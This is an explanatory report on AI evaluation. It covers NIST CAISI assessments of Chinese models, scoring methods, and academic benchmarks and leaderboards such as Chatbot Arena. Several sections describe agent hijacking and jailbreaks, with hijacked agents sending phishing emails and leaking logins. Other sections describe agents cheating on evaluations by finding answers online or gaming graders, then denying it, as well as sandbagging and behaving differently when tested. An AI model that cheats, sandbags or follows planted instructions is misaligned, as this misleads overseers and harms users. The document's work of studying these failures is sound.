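The size of the American lead depended heavily on the type of task. NIST's *CAISI Evaluation of Kimi K2 Thinking* reports that on MMLU-Pro, a broad multiple-choice exam, the best American model scored 90.2 percent and DeepSeek V3.1 scored 89.0. On Cybench, a set of hacking-contest exercises that require using tools to work through long problems, GPT-5 solved 73.5 percent and V3.1 solved 40.0.

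DeepSeek's models did much worse than American ones on security. NIST's *CAISI Evaluation of DeepSeek AI Models Finds Shortcomings and Risks* covers agent hijacking, in which an AI agent follows instructions that someone has planted in material it reads, instead of following its user's. In a simulated environment, agents built on DeepSeek's most secure model were on average 12 times as likely to follow planted instructions as agents built on American frontier models. The hijacked agents sent phishing emails, ran malware and gave away login details. With a common jailbreak, which is a prompt written to get around refusals, the same DeepSeek model answered 94 percent of overtly malicious requests, compared with 8 percent for the American reference models. DeepSeek's models also echoed four times as many inaccurate and misleading Chinese Communist Party narratives as the American models did.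 Minor choices of method are unlikely to explain gaps this large.

The report on Kimi K2 Thinking, a model from the Chinese company Moonshot AI, followed in December 2025. NIST called the model the most capable from China so far but only a modest improvement on V3.1, particularly in cyber and mathematics. The scores are more favorable than that summary. Kimi matched V3.1 on Cybench, but it gained about 7 points on each of two mathematics benchmarks, where it beat Opus 4, and 14 points on CVE-Bench, in which a model has to attack a server through a known flaw. The model was heavily censored in Chinese, agreeing with about 26 percent of the party's talking points, but much less so in English, where it agreed with 7 percent.

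The center tested DeepSeek V4 Pro in April 2026. According to scores DeepSeek had already published, the model was about as capable as Opus 4.6 and GPT-5.4, which were two months old. In NIST's *CAISI Evaluation of DeepSeek V4 Pro* (2026), the center found it closer to GPT-5, which was eight months old. The table below combines scores from that evaluation with those from NIST's *Assessment of Z.ai's GLM-5.2* (2026), which covers an open-weight model that the Chinese developer Z.ai released on 16 June. Opus 4.6 and Mythos Preview are Anthropic's, and GPT-5.5 is OpenAI's.

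| Benchmark | What the model has to do | Opus 4.6 | GPT-5.5 | Mythos Preview | DeepSeek V4 Pro | GLM-5.2 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| ExploitBench | Build attacks on known browser flaws | – | 41% | 57% | – | 21% |
| CTF-Archive-Diamond | Solve hard hacking exercises | 46% | 71% | 66% | 32% | 39% |
| PortBench | Rewrite a program in another language | 60% | 78% | 80% | 44% | 42% |
| ARC-AGI-2 | Solve abstract reasoning puzzles | 63% | 79% | – | 46% | – |
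| SWE-bench Verified | Fix real bugs in open-source software | 79% | 81% | 90% | 74% | 75% |
| FrontierScience | Solve science olympiad problems | 72% | 79% | 83% | 74% | 75% |
| GPQA-Diamond | Answer graduate-level science questions | 91% | 96% | 93% | 90% | 91% |
| Three mathematics contests, averaged | Solve advanced high school problems | 94% | 98% | 97% | 96% | 97% |

The Chinese models are close to the American ones in the lower half of the table and far behind them in the upper half. DeepSeek and the center could therefore both report accurate scores but disagree about how good V4 was because they chose different rows.

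Memorization could explain part of the pattern, since PortBench is secret and only a few outsiders may have seen the ARC-AGI-2 puzzles the center used. But CTF-Archive is public, and V4 did badly there too. The Chinese models may be weaker at long tasks with many steps, whether the questions are new or old.

NIST says the center committed to its benchmarks before seeing the results, which is an important safeguard against bias. Unfortunately, in the chart that compares DeepSeek's results with the center's, the center's side shows only benchmarks on which V4 lags. The full table is on the same page, but many people will look only at the chart.

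### Turning many scores into one

The claim that V4 was eight months behind comes from a single number for each model. The center calculates it roughly as follows:

1. It makes a table with a row for each of about 35 models and a column for each task on 15 or 16 benchmarks. Many cells stay empty because hardly any model takes every test.
2. It assumes that a model's chance of solving a task depends only on the model's ability minus the task's difficulty, as in the simplest item response formula.
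3. Software finds the abilities and difficulties that best fit the successes and failures in the table.
4. The center converts the abilities to a scale on which 400 extra points multiply the odds of solving any given task by ten.
5. It looks for the American model with about the same ability and checks when that model came out.

An invented example shows how the method can compare models that never took the same test. It assumes that all the tasks within a benchmark are equally difficult. An old model solves half the tasks on an old benchmark. A middling model solves 90 percent of the old benchmark and half of a new, harder one. A new model solves 90 percent of the new benchmark and was never tested on the old one.

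A success rate of 50 percent means odds of 1 to 1, and 90 percent means odds of 9 to 1. The middling model therefore has 9 times the old model's odds on any task, and the new model has 9 times the middling model's, or 81 times the old model's. The new model should therefore solve 81/82 of the old benchmark, or about 99 percent. On the center's scale, each factor of 9 adds 400 × log₁₀ 9, or about 382 points. The center's GLM-5.2 analysis includes six older benchmarks that link early models to recent ones in this way.

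In the May 2026 report, V4 had 800 points, Opus 4.6 had 999 and GPT-5.5 had 1,260. GPT-5.5's lead of 460 points over V4 multiplies the odds of solving a task by 10^(460/400), or about 14. If V4 had an even chance of solving a task, GPT-5.5 would solve it about 93 percent of the time and Opus 4.6 about 76 percent.

GLM-5.2 performed about as well as GPT-5.2, which OpenAI had released six months earlier. In a separate calculation using only cyber benchmarks, it performed about as well as Opus 4.6, which was four months old. The estimated Chinese lag fell from eight months in April to six in June, but a change in tests could account for part of that drop. The 15 benchmarks behind the six-month estimate don't include ARC-AGI-2, on which V4 had done badly.

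A single ability score also can't describe a model that is strong in one field and weak in another. GLM-5.2 would have been nearly level with Mythos Preview if the center had used only science exams and mathematics, but the gap would have been very large if it had used only ExploitBench. For V4, NIST weighted five fields equally, so three mathematics contests together counted as much as all of software engineering. That choice is reasonable, but the formula doesn't require it. The contests also add little information, because every recent model gets nearly everything right. NIST doesn't explain how it handled partial credit on PortBench and ExploitBench, although the formula is meant for tasks that a model either solves or doesn't.

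### GLM-5.2 beside its developer's claims

Z.ai called GLM-5.2 the strongest open-source model on standard coding benchmarks and placed it roughly between Anthropic's Opus 4.7 and Opus 4.8. The center agreed with the first claim, judging GLM-5.2 probably the strongest open-weight model for coding when it came out, and probably the most capable overall. But on PortBench, which Z.ai could not have trained on, GLM-5.2 scored 42 percent and the older Opus 4.6 scored 60 percent. Z.ai published no results on cyber capabilities, agent hijacking or safeguards, so no comparison is possible in those areas.

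To give GLM-5.2 a fair chance, the center used Z.ai's recommended settings and reproduced two of Z.ai's published scores to make sure that it had installed the model properly. NIST takes the same precaution with face recognition programs. For the mathematics contests, the center used a prompt from Z.ai with instructions for laying out the answer. Scores were 5 to 10 percent lower without that prompt, a bigger difference than the gap between GLM-5.2 and the best American models on those contests. An evaluator who skipped the prompt might therefore have reported an American lead that was caused by formatting.

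To test the model's safeguards, the center sent it 30 clearly malicious cyber requests, and the model refused most of them. Public jailbreaks did little to get past the refusals and often made its answers less detailed. But when the center gave it ten tasks that required building a working attack, with no openly malicious wording, the model never refused, even over hundreds of steps. The safeguards would therefore do little to stop a hacker who doesn't state a malicious purpose.

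GLM-5.2 also answered sensitive biology questions more often than the American models did, though less often than other Chinese ones. The center scored only whether the model answered and in how much detail, not whether the answers were right, so the test doesn't measure how much the model knows about dangerous biology.

GLM-5.2 did well in the agent hijacking tests. None of 31 public attacks ever succeeded against it. The center then used software to search for attacks tailored to each model, and GLM-5.2 resisted these attacks longer than the other open-weight models but not as long as the closed American ones. That search covered only one malicious task and one way of delivering it, so it is weaker evidence than the test with public attacks.

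### A simulated company and a chemistry exam

The tests of Kimi K3 that NIST's AI center ran with UK AISI were closer to a real attack than most benchmarks are. Moonshot AI had put the model online on 16 July 2026 and planned to let people download it by 27 July. *UK AISI / CAISI Preliminary Assessment of Kimi K3's Cyber Capabilities* (2026) appeared on 23 July, so companies could learn something about the model before anyone could run it privately.

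The two institutes tested the model on a simulated corporate network with about 20 machines. A full attack takes 32 steps, and a human expert would need about 20 hours. Kimi K3 reached step 17 on average, compared with step 11 for GLM-5.2 and 28.5 for the most capable American models. It finished the attack in one of ten attempts. NIST concludes that Kimi K3 can attack small, weakly defended networks by itself if someone directs it and gives it a way in. The simulated network had no defenders, and the model was not penalized for setting off alarms, so the result is weak evidence of how it would do against well-defended companies.

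On ExploitBench, Kimi K3 scored 32 percent. It never managed to run its own code on the target, which the best American models did on 20 of 41 tasks on average. The same report gives GLM-5.2 a score of 24 percent, whereas the center's report from that month gives 21.4 with a stated margin of 0.9. NIST doesn't explain the difference, which is too small to affect any conclusion but suggests that the stated margins leave out some of the variation between set-ups.

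The center has published much less about chemistry, the third danger in its mandate. In October 2026, Scale AI released DualChem, a benchmark it had developed with the center. It has 600 questions whose answers could serve good or bad purposes, and Scale tried it on roughly 30 frontier models. They got about half of the questions right, and the best model got about 67 percent. FedScoop's *Scale publishes first AI benchmark through CAISSI partnership* reports that models usually answered even when they recognized that a question might be dangerous. Scale's research lead says the company wanted to study how much help a novice could get from a model, but the benchmark tests only the models' answers, so it can't measure that uplift.

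### When the model cheats

These scores are valid only if the models that passed a test did the task. In late 2025 the center searched its old records for agents that had scored well without the skill being tested. Hamin and Edelman, two researchers at the center, count this as cheating even if the model broke no explicit rule, because the measurement is still wrong.

They distinguish two kinds. In solution contamination, the agent finds information that gives away the answer, such as someone else's published solution. In grader gaming, it satisfies the scoring software without doing what the evaluator wanted.

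There were too many transcripts for people to read, so the center built an AI tool to search them for cheating, and people checked the successful cases it reported. The share of runs that succeeded by cheating was 0.3 percent on Cybench, about 0.3 percent on SWE-bench Verified, and 4.8 percent on the center's own version of CVE-Bench. These are lower bounds, since the tool may have missed cases. NIST's *Examples of cheating in CAISI's agent evaluations* reports that attempts to cheat were much more common than successes.

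A cheating rate of 0.3 percent hardly matters for a score with a margin of several points, but a rate of 4.8 percent does. In the Kimi K2 Thinking report, models solved between 27 and 67 percent of CVE-Bench. If a model passes half of its runs and cheats at the average rate of 4.8 percent, about one in ten of its successes is false. Cheating also distorts comparisons between models, because a model that exploits every loophole gains an advantage over one that follows the evaluator's intentions.

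The center was partly at fault. It had never told the models not to look up solutions to the Cybench exercises, so "cheating" is a somewhat harsh word for this. It had also been running SWE-bench Verified with internet access while other evaluators ran it without, which it discovered only by reading transcripts they had posted. According to NIST's *Practices for detecting and preventing evaluation cheating*, the center has since run coding tests offline, limited cyber tests to approved websites, and rewritten unclear rules.

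Other evaluators have found larger effects. When Scale AI blocked access to a website that hosted many benchmarks, models' performance fell by about 15 percent. Researchers at Carnegie Mellon and Anthropic made impossible versions of common tests, which a model could pass only by cheating. NIST's *Background* recounts that some leading models cheated in most cases, and that more capable models generally cheated more often. In July 2026, UK AISI reported that every model it had tested for cheating attempted it, including recent ones from OpenAI and Anthropic. CyberScoop reports that the models often didn't admit to cheating when asked.

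A reader should therefore trust an agent's score more if the evaluator has searched the transcripts for cheating and explains how. NIST's *Analyzing Transcripts from AI Agent Evaluations* describes a joint paper by the center and UK AISI on building tools for such searches. The GLM-5.2 report details budgets and settings but doesn't state whether anyone searched its transcripts or what they found. Including a sentence on this in every report would take the center almost no effort.

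### Does the model know that it is a test?

A model might also behave differently if it detects that it is being tested. It could refuse more requests than in ordinary use, making its safeguards look better than they are. It could also deliberately do badly, which evaluators call sandbagging, and hide a dangerous ability.

There is little public evidence on this, and most of it comes from Britain. CMS's *Are AI models deliberately underperforming to evade control?* (2026) reports that UK AISI found models can sometimes sandbag when prompted to, but had no evidence that they do so spontaneously. In a later UK AISI study of four models, the models could not reliably tell a test from real use, and the researchers confirmed no case of deliberate sabotage. That account deserves some caution because it comes from a summary on the website Nexairi Mentis. The study is from April 2026 and includes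 models from 2025, and newer models may be better at recognizing tests.

The center's reports on V4 and GLM-5.2 don't discuss the problem of models recognizing that they are being tested. In at least one of its older tests, a model could easily have recognized this. The instructions for CVE-Bench told the model that its actions would be monitored and that it would "fail the interview" if it looked up certain information.

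The consequence for capability scores is modest, because if a model held back, its score is still a useful minimum for what it can do. Refusal rates are more worrying, since a model that behaves well only when it suspects a test would look safer than it is.

### Do the reports favour American companies?

All five reports since 2024 are about Chinese open-weight models, and the government presented the first as a victory. Commerce Secretary Howard Lutnick announced that "American AI dominates" and described the report as a comparison of American and "adversary AI", a phrase that South China Morning Post's *Tech war* (2025) repeated. NIST publishes its tables of face recognition programs without this kind of commentary. Readers in China or Europe could reasonably wonder whether the center would have published the opposite result.

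The center has good reasons for its choice of models. The AI Action Plan requires it to publish evaluations of Chinese frontier models, and open-weight models are the ones it can test without a developer's help. The reports also contain more about American models than their titles suggest. The GLM-5.2 report gives capability scores for Mythos Preview, Opus 4.8 and GPT-5.5 with their outer layer of safeguards switched off, a configuration ordinary customers can't get.

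The complaint about prices is stronger. In September 2025, NIST announced that DeepSeek's models "cost more to use than comparable U.S. models". It based this claim on one American model, which Axios' *AI standards institute sounds alarm over DeepSeek* (2025) identifies as GPT-5 mini. That model cost 35 percent less on average than DeepSeek's best to reach similar performance on 13 benchmarks. This shows that buyers had a cheaper American option, but not that American models in general were cheaper.

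The center was more careful with V4. It excluded every American model that did significantly worse than V4 on public benchmarks or cost significantly more per token, the unit of text by which developers bill. That left only GPT-5.4 mini. V4 was cheaper on five of seven benchmarks, with results ranging from 53 percent cheaper to 41 percent more expensive. It would be hard to accuse the center of rigging this comparison, since its rule picked the American model most likely to win on price and that model still lost on most benchmarks.

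Even so, which model is cheaper depends on the job. V4 cost $1.74 per million tokens of new input and $3.48 per million of output, while GPT-5.4 mini cost $0.75 and $4.50. At those prices, reading a document of 100,000 tokens and replying in 1,000 costs about 18 cents with V4 and 8 cents with GPT-5.4 mini. Reading a question of 1,000 tokens and writing 20,000 to work out the answer costs about 7 cents with V4 and 9 cents with GPT-5.4 mini. The benchmark that most resembles a buyer's own work is therefore a better guide than the average. Users can also run an open-weight model on their own hardware, where the developer's prices don't apply.

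The safeguard comparisons have a similar difficulty. In its GLM-5.2 evaluation, the center tested the American models with the extra filters that come with their public versions, and the Chinese models without added filters. This is a fair comparison for someone who plans to download and run GLM-5.2, and it is the right test for misuse, because a criminal who runs a model privately won't install filters. It may be unfair to Z.ai's own online service, which the center didn't test. NIST acknowledges that results there could differ, especially on security and safeguards.

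The center's published results suggest that it doesn't hide bad news for American companies. It reported that V4 was usually cheaper than its closest American rival and that GLM-5.2 resisted every public hijacking attack, though neither finding helped the administration's case.

The center's silence about unreleased American models is harder to defend. Transformer points out that OpenAI's system card for GPT-5.6 and Anthropic's for Mythos and Fable list several vulnerabilities found by UK AISI and none found by the center. Outsiders can't tell whether the center found none or reported some privately and the companies didn't mention them. There are good reasons to withhold some results, since describing an unfixed weakness helps attackers, and developers might stop sharing unreleased models if their secrets leaked. But neither reason explains why the center, which published full reports on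 Claude and o1 in 2024, can't at least list which models it tested, when, and for what.

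## What do universities add?

University researchers can test any model on the market and publish their findings as freely about American models as about Chinese ones. They also write many of the tests that others run, including some that NIST's AI center uses. But they usually have little money, and they depend on models that companies can change or withhold.

### Building the tests

In 2022 it was hard to compare language models because each developer chose which benchmarks to report. A Stanford team led by Percy Liang ran 30 models on the same tasks with the same prompts, in a project called Holistic Evaluation of Language Models (HELM). Before HELM, the average model had results for about 18 percent of the project's core tasks, and some well-known models had no task in common. The team raised the figure to 96 percent.

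HELM suited models that answer a prompt with text, but developers soon began turning those models into agents. In *Holistic Agent Leaderboard*, Kapoor, Stroebl and colleagues (2025), including Liang, credit HELM with helping to standardize language model testing. They argue that agents need different testing tools because an agent may work through hundreds of thousands of tokens, use a browser and get stuck in a loop.

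Researchers at Princeton published SWE-bench in 2023. It consists of 2,294 problems that users had reported in 12 open-source Python projects and that programmers had since fixed. A model gets the report and the code as it was before the fix, and has to write its own fix. Software then grades the result by running the project's tests. The best model at the time, Claude 2, solved about 2 percent of the problems.

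SWE-bench became the standard measure of coding ability, and its popularity made it less useful over time. Some of the problems were unfair or badly described, so in 2024 OpenAI released SWE-bench Verified, a set of 500 that human programmers had checked. By 2026 the best models had little room left to improve on that set, and OpenAI had abandoned the benchmark because of what its own audits found. Since the problems and their fixes are public, a developer would struggle to keep them out of its training data. Keeping them secret would have prevented this, but a secret test that only Princeton could run would probably never have become a standard.

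### Running tests for everyone

By 2025 many benchmarks existed for agents, but published results rarely allowed a fair comparison. Kapoor and colleagues chose nine for their study, covering coding, web browsing, scientific work and customer service. Only two of the nine had been used to test four or more of the study's models with the same harness.

A leaderboard hosted by Princeton comes with shared software for testing AI agents. The software runs tests in parallel on hundreds of virtual machines, which cuts the time from weeks to hours. It also records every step and adds up the cost. The leaderboard team tested nine models in 21,730 runs for about $40,000, or less than $2 a run.

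The cost of testing an agent varied widely by benchmark, from an average of $13 on the cheapest to more than $450 on the most expensive, a web browsing test called Online Mind2Web. The team left Claude Opus 4.1 out of that test because including it would have cost about $20,000, half as much as the entire study.

The choice of harness had large effects. On Online Mind2Web, Claude Sonnet 4 in one harness cost $1,577 and GPT-5 in another cost $171, although their accuracy differed by only two percentage points. Claude models did better in the first harness and OpenAI's models in the second, so an evaluator who used only one would have unintentionally favoured one company. In 21 of 36 comparisons, the setting with more reasoning had equal or lower accuracy.

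The leaderboard plots accuracy against cost to find the agents worth paying for, which make up the Pareto frontier. Suppose agent A solves 20 percent of a benchmark for $10, agent B solves 50 percent for $100, and agent C solves 35 percent for $70. A buyer who sends a third of the tasks to A and the rest to B also pays $70 but solves 40 percent, so C is not on the frontier. In the study, the most expensive model reached the frontier on only one of the nine benchmarks, while the cheap Gemini 2.0 Flash reached it on seven.

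Kapoor and colleagues found problems in the logs that the scores did not show. They searched the logs with an AI tool and checked a sample of its findings by hand. In eight cases on one benchmark, agents had found the answers online. On other benchmarks, agents wrote code that returned a plausible result just to pass the tests. Some agents used the wrong credit card to book a flight, a kind of costly failure that is not visible in an average score.

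Some of the faults were in the tests. On three benchmarks, agents ran into an obstacle such as a crashed browser or a missing file in roughly 40 percent of the tasks they failed, so a low score may partly reflect the set-up. One of the official harnesses for τ-bench, the customer service benchmark, contained examples from the test. The team discovered this only after paying for the runs, and dropped the results. It has published all its logs, about 2.5 billion tokens, so that others can look for mistakes it missed.

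In 2026 the Princeton researchers studied reliability using the repeated runs they described to NIST, and moved on to longer tasks. In *Can AI agents conduct open-ended AI research?*, Kirgis, Kapoor and colleagues (2026) mention an earlier experiment in which an agent built and released an iPhone app on its own. They also cite work showing that agents reproduce published research far better than they did two years ago. Long, realistic tasks are more informative than quick exercises, but evaluators can manage only a few because they have to study each log in full. Kapoor, who is moving to Berkeley, told the Associated Press in November 2026 that there is still no standard process for testing how safely agents act, even for tasks as simple as booking a flight.

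### Checking the tests

A benchmark can run without errors and still measure the wrong thing. A test has construct validity if a high score indicates the ability the test is supposed to measure. NIST touches on this in its draft guidance by asking evaluators to record whether a benchmark is only a proxy.

*Measuring what Matters* (2025), a review led by Andrew Bean at Oxford, examined construct validity in 445 articles from leading conferences on machine learning and language processing. The reviewers screened the proceedings, then read and annotated the selected benchmarks. They warn that a weak link between a task and the ability it is meant to measure can mislead scientists and governments, and they offer a checklist for people who write benchmarks. A review like this can show that a benchmark's designers didn't justify their claims, but that doesn't prove the claims false.

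*What AI Benchmarks Actually Measure* (2026) applies two older ideas about measurement to 56 benchmarks. Convergent validity means that two tests of the same ability should agree. Discriminant validity means that tests of different abilities shouldn't agree too closely. If models' scores on a reasoning test matched their vocabulary scores more closely than their scores on a second reasoning test, the first test would probably be mislabeled. Researchers can often check this with public scores.

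A sensible test can also go wrong because of how its operators run it. Visitors to Chatbot Arena, which began as a research project at Berkeley in 2023, compare two anonymous answers to their question and vote for the better one. The site turns the votes into scores with the Bradley-Terry model, which can rank two AI models that were never compared directly if both were compared with the same others. As on the scale NIST's AI center uses, a lead of 100 points means winning about 64 percent of the time. Developers often quote their Arena ranking when they announce a model.

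Singh, Nan and colleagues (2025) investigated this ranking in *The Leaderboard Illusion*, using records of two million votes on 243 models. The team came from Cohere, an AI company, and from universities including Princeton, Stanford and MIT. Cohere has a stake in the outcome because it enters its own models in the Arena, as the team acknowledges. It started looking into the Arena after one of those models seemed to appear unusually rarely.

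"The Leaderboard Illusion" found that some companies had privately tested many versions of a model on Chatbot Arena, which ranks models by users' votes, and published a score only for the version they released. Meta had 27 private versions in the Arena shortly before it released Llama 4 in 2025, while academic labs had none.

Picking the best of many scores exaggerates quality even if the versions are identical, because each score is partly luck. To demonstrate this, Singh and colleagues entered the same Cohere model twice under different names. One copy scored 1,052 and the other 1,069, each with a margin of about 20 points, and four other models ranked between them. With 27 identical copies and a margin of that size, the best copy would score about 22 points too high on average. A 22-point lead is modest, equivalent to winning about 53 percent of votes head-to-head, but it can move a model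 up several places in a crowded ranking.

Companies don't submit identical copies. Singh and colleagues also entered two versions of a larger model that had looked about equally good in Cohere's own tests. These scored 1,059 and 1,097, with nine other models between them. In their simulation, the expected best score rose with the number of versions. They report a gain of about 100 points from 10 versions in one part of the paper and about 50 points from 20 versions in another, which can't both be right for the same simulation.

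The ranking's operators, now called Arena, rejected much of this. They correctly objected that the simulation's result depends on how much the versions differ in quality, which Singh and colleagues had assumed. Arena estimated the true effect at about 11 points after 50 private tests and 3,000 votes, and argued that it fades as new people vote. If the first 3,000 votes overrate a model by 11 points and the next 3,000 are unbiased, the error falls by about half. Arena also noted that the scores of the two identical copies were within each other's margins of error, and that any developer may test several versions.

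Some of the dispute comes from how open models are counted. Arena complained that Singh and colleagues put open models' share of the data at only 8.8 percent, when the true share was 40.9 percent. But the figure in the paper, 8.9 percent, covers only fully open-source models. Singh and colleagues attribute another 29.7 percent to open-weight models, for a total of 38.6 percent, which is close to Arena's number.

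Arena's best argument is that private testing helps companies find their best model, which is good for users. Any lasting difference between versions reflects a real preference among voters. But a company that tries 27 versions has an advantage over a university that tries one, and readers couldn't tell how many versions each had tried. Simon Willison, a software developer who writes about AI, complained that Arena's first response ignored this point. Singh and colleagues wanted Arena to publish every score and to limit each company to, for example, three private versions at a time. Arena instead promised to label a model's score provisional until it has 2,000 fresh votes, but only if the company had tested more than ten versions at once.

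Frequent testing may also benefit companies because they can collect the questions that visitors ask their models. Singh and colleagues estimate that Google and OpenAI each received about a fifth of all the data. When the researchers trained a model on a mixture that was 70 percent Arena data, its win rate on a related benchmark rose from 23.5 to 49.9 percent, while its performance on other tasks improved little. Arena replied that the benchmark has only 500 questions and that an AI model judges the answers, so the gain may not carry over to human voters. That is a fair objection to the size of the effect, but the experiment still suggests that a developer can train for this kind of test without making its model much better at other things.

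Singh and colleagues also found that 205 of the 243 models had almost stopped appearing, although Arena officially listed only 47 as retired. This matters because the Bradley-Terry model relies on chains of shared opponents, which weaken when models disappear. Arena agreed to some changes, including marking retired models clearly, but kept the practice the outside researchers objected to most.

### Checking claims and disclosure

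Other researchers examine what companies tell the public. *The 2025 Foundation Model Transparency Index* (2025) is the third edition of a Stanford project that scores developers out of 100 on how much they disclose. The average fell from 58 in 2024 to 40 in 2025. The new edition changed some questions and added companies, so the drop doesn't prove that the same companies became more secretive. For example, if ten companies average 58 and three newcomers score 15, the average falls to 48 even though the original ten companies' scores haven't changed.

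The index's detailed results are more useful than its average score. Companies usually disclose that they tested a model's capabilities and risks, but they disclose less about their methods, the role of outsiders, and whether the test questions overlapped with the training data. The five members of the Frontier Model Forum in the index all scored in the middle. The Stanford team suspects that big companies want to avoid an embarrassing rank but have little reason to aim for a high one. The index measures openness, not safety, so a company that admits it skipped a test could score higher than one that ran the test but didn't disclose it.

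Kirgis and colleagues checked whether AI agents can do AI research by themselves, as developers and forecasters increasingly suggest they soon will. In July 2026 OpenAI advertised that GPT-5.6 Sol had helped to train a smaller model and saved its researchers weeks, but Kirgis and colleagues note that the 81-page system card doesn't mention this.

Most tests of this ability use tasks that software can score, such as making a training program run faster. A few developers have submitted papers written by AI to conferences, where reviewers don't know who wrote them. But a developer can submit many papers and mention only those accepted, just as a company could with private versions in the Arena. Reviewers are also inconsistent. NeurIPS, a leading AI conference, twice had two committees judge the same papers, and found that about half of the accepted papers would have been rejected if reviewed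 again.

Kirgis and colleagues tried a method they call shadow evaluation:

1. They found researchers who had submitted a paper to NeurIPS but not yet published it, so no model could have seen the answer.
2. They gave an AI agent the paper's central question, six days, a $3,000 budget for using the model, and access to powerful chips for experiments.
3. The agent wrote a paper of its own.
4. The original researchers graded it as if they were reviewing for the conference, from 1 (strong reject) to 6 (strong accept).

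They did this for two papers, one on the "personas" that language models adopt and one on detecting when a model for tables of data has become unreliable. The agents ran on Claude Opus 4.8. The first paper scored 2 and the second 1.

The agents handled the engineering well. They reviewed the literature, repaired broken computing environments and ran hundreds of experiments, with almost no technical help. Kirgis and colleagues had surveyed their own colleagues in advance, and nine of the eleven who answered that question had expected the agent to get stuck on errors it couldn't fix. The agents also didn't falsify their results. Helper agents misreported results five times, but the main agent caught every case.

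Both agents failed on judgement. The agent working on personas had planned 42 hours of exploration but settled on an approach after five. The other agent considered six approaches, rejected them all within 14 hours after small experiments, and wrote a paper arguing that the problem had no solution of the kind it was looking for. Viet Nguyen, whose question it was, called this "a huge leap". AI reviewers repeatedly told both agents that their papers weren't good enough, and the agents added caveats in response. Both finished with more than half of their model budget unspent.

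Kirgis and colleagues repeated the second task with GPT-5.6 Sol in OpenAI's own harness, in case their own set-up had caused the earlier mistakes. This agent spent its $3,000 in just over two days but made many of them again.

The graders knew that an AI had written the papers, and may have preferred their own way of answering the question. Some of the core team were already known for doubting that AI will soon improve itself at a runaway pace. One of them had co-authored the second original paper and helped to review the agent's version. Kirgis and colleagues disclose all this and have released the reviews and many of the logs. Bias probably doesn't explain scores as low as 1 and 2, especially since both papers exceeded the conference's page limit, which alone would have led to rejection. The small sample is a bigger problem. Two questions are enough to show that good engineering doesn't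 guarantee good research, but not to show how often agents fail or whether developers need this kind of research to make faster progress.

### What more money would change

The strongest argument for university work is that others can examine and challenge it. Arena could dispute the simulation because Singh and colleagues had described it, and a sceptical reader can check Kirgis and colleagues' conclusions against the graders' reviews. Academics also study subjects that a national security office probably never would, from airline customer service to the quality of other people's benchmarks. They can also criticize a popular ranking or a famous company without asking the people who run it for approval.

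Peer review is slow, and it is so inconsistent that it adds less than its reputation suggests. *The Leaderboard Illusion* was posted as a preprint in April 2025, and NeurIPS, which accepted the paper, met that December. The findings would have been far less useful after such a wait, so researchers post their work before review. Readers then get it while it is still useful but have to catch mistakes themselves, such as the two conflicting figures from the simulation.

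Even a preprint goes out of date quickly. Kirgis and colleagues tested Opus 4.8 in the summer of 2026, and by October Arena was already ranking Opus 5.5, according to UA.News' *Arena raises $200 million at a $3.1 billion valuation*. With more money, a university could hire engineers to rerun its tests whenever a new model appears, since this work is tedious and rarely earns a doctorate. Money can't speed up the experts' work in the same way, because each shadow evaluation needs a high-quality unpublished paper and researchers willing to spend days grading an attempt to answer their own research question.

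Computing is the easiest limit to remove. The $40,000 for the Holistic Agent Leaderboard is 0.4 percent of the yearly budget of NIST's AI center, and another $20,000 would have filled the gap for Opus 4.1. But costs rise steeply as tasks get longer. The leaderboard's runs cost less than $2 each on average, while running GPT-5.6 Sol on a single research question cost $3,000. At that rate, a benchmark of 100 such questions would cost $300,000 per model with one attempt at each question.

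The source of funding also matters. OpenAI credits and foundation grants supported both the leaderboard and the experiment with GPT-5.6 Sol. Adan and colleagues warn against relying on such credits, but they consider a grant to be under the evaluator's control for as long as it lasts. Universities could use grants to buy the same access at the normal price instead of accepting credits.

Companies still decide which models and abilities customers can buy. Kirgis and colleagues couldn't test Anthropic's strongest model, Fable 5, on their task because Anthropic had deliberately limited the model's abilities in frontier AI research, and ordinary customers couldn't pay to remove that limit. Kapoor and colleagues found that some providers replace a model without notice and keep the same name. Researchers who probe a model too hard may lose their accounts or face legal threats. These problems call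 for agreements or laws, however large the researchers' budget is.

Evaluators often leave universities to work for the companies they evaluate, which is an obvious problem for the field. Kevin Klyman, one of the researchers behind the transparency index, started at Google in October 2025. The team had finalized the scores by then and he took no further part, so his move doesn't discredit the scores. Higher salaries would keep some researchers in universities, but others leave because companies have models and data that no university has.

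The same can happen to a whole project. Chatbot Arena became a company in April 2025, the month *The Leaderboard Illusion* appeared. Two of its founders were postdoctoral researchers at Berkeley, and the third, Ion Stoica, is a professor there. The Next Web's *Arena, the AI leaderboard everyone uses* (2026) reports that a paid evaluation service Arena launched in September 2025 was earning revenue at a rate of $100 million a year by June 2026. The company, then called LMArena, named OpenAI, Google and xAI among the developers it works with (LMArena, 2026). The public ranking therefore now belongs to a business that earns money from AI labs. Investors valued the company at $3.1 billion in October 2026.

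This isn't necessarily bad for the ranking. The company can afford far more staff than a research group, and it needs people to believe its results. Arena can still be independent while being paid by developers, but outsiders now have to ask the same questions about it as about any paid assessor.

A research grant might have kept the project at Berkeley a little longer, but it could hardly have matched what investors were offering. According to CNA's *AI startup LMArena triples its valuation to $1.7 billion in latest fundraise*, the University of California's investment arm co-led both the $100 million round in May 2025 and the $150 million round in January 2026. The university therefore now has a financial interest in a ranking that its researchers started.

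## What access does an outside evaluator need?

Universities cannot buy some kinds of access, because companies decide which versions of a model outsiders may test and how closely they may examine them. How much this matters depends on what the evaluator wants to know.

Suppose an evaluator asks a new model to write a working attack on a known flaw in web server software and gets the reply "I can't help with that." The model may be unable to write the attack. Or it may be able to, but it was trained to refuse, or a separate filter blocked the request before it reached the model. From outside, these cases look the same. The difference matters because someone who gets past the safeguards or steals the model can get a working attack from it only if it is able to write one.

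### What queries can establish

With an ordinary customer account, the evaluator can rephrase the request, split it into innocent-looking parts or try public jailbreaks. One success settles the matter, because it proves that the model has the ability and that its safeguards can fail. Repeated refusals prove much less. If *n* independent attempts all fail, the highest success rate *p* that is still plausible, at 95 percent confidence, is the solution of

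(1 − *p*)^*n* = 0.05

which is roughly 3/*n*. Fifty refusals are therefore compatible with a success rate of up to 6 percent, and 3,000 refusals with a rate of up to 0.1 percent. Even after 3,000 refusals, the evaluator knows nothing about kinds of request that nobody thought to try.

*Expanding External Access to Frontier AI Models for Dangerous Capability Evaluations* (Charnock, Tlaie and colleagues, 2026) points out that limits on customer accounts may prevent an evaluator from sending enough requests for a statistically meaningful result. The results also come after release, too late to affect the developer's decision.

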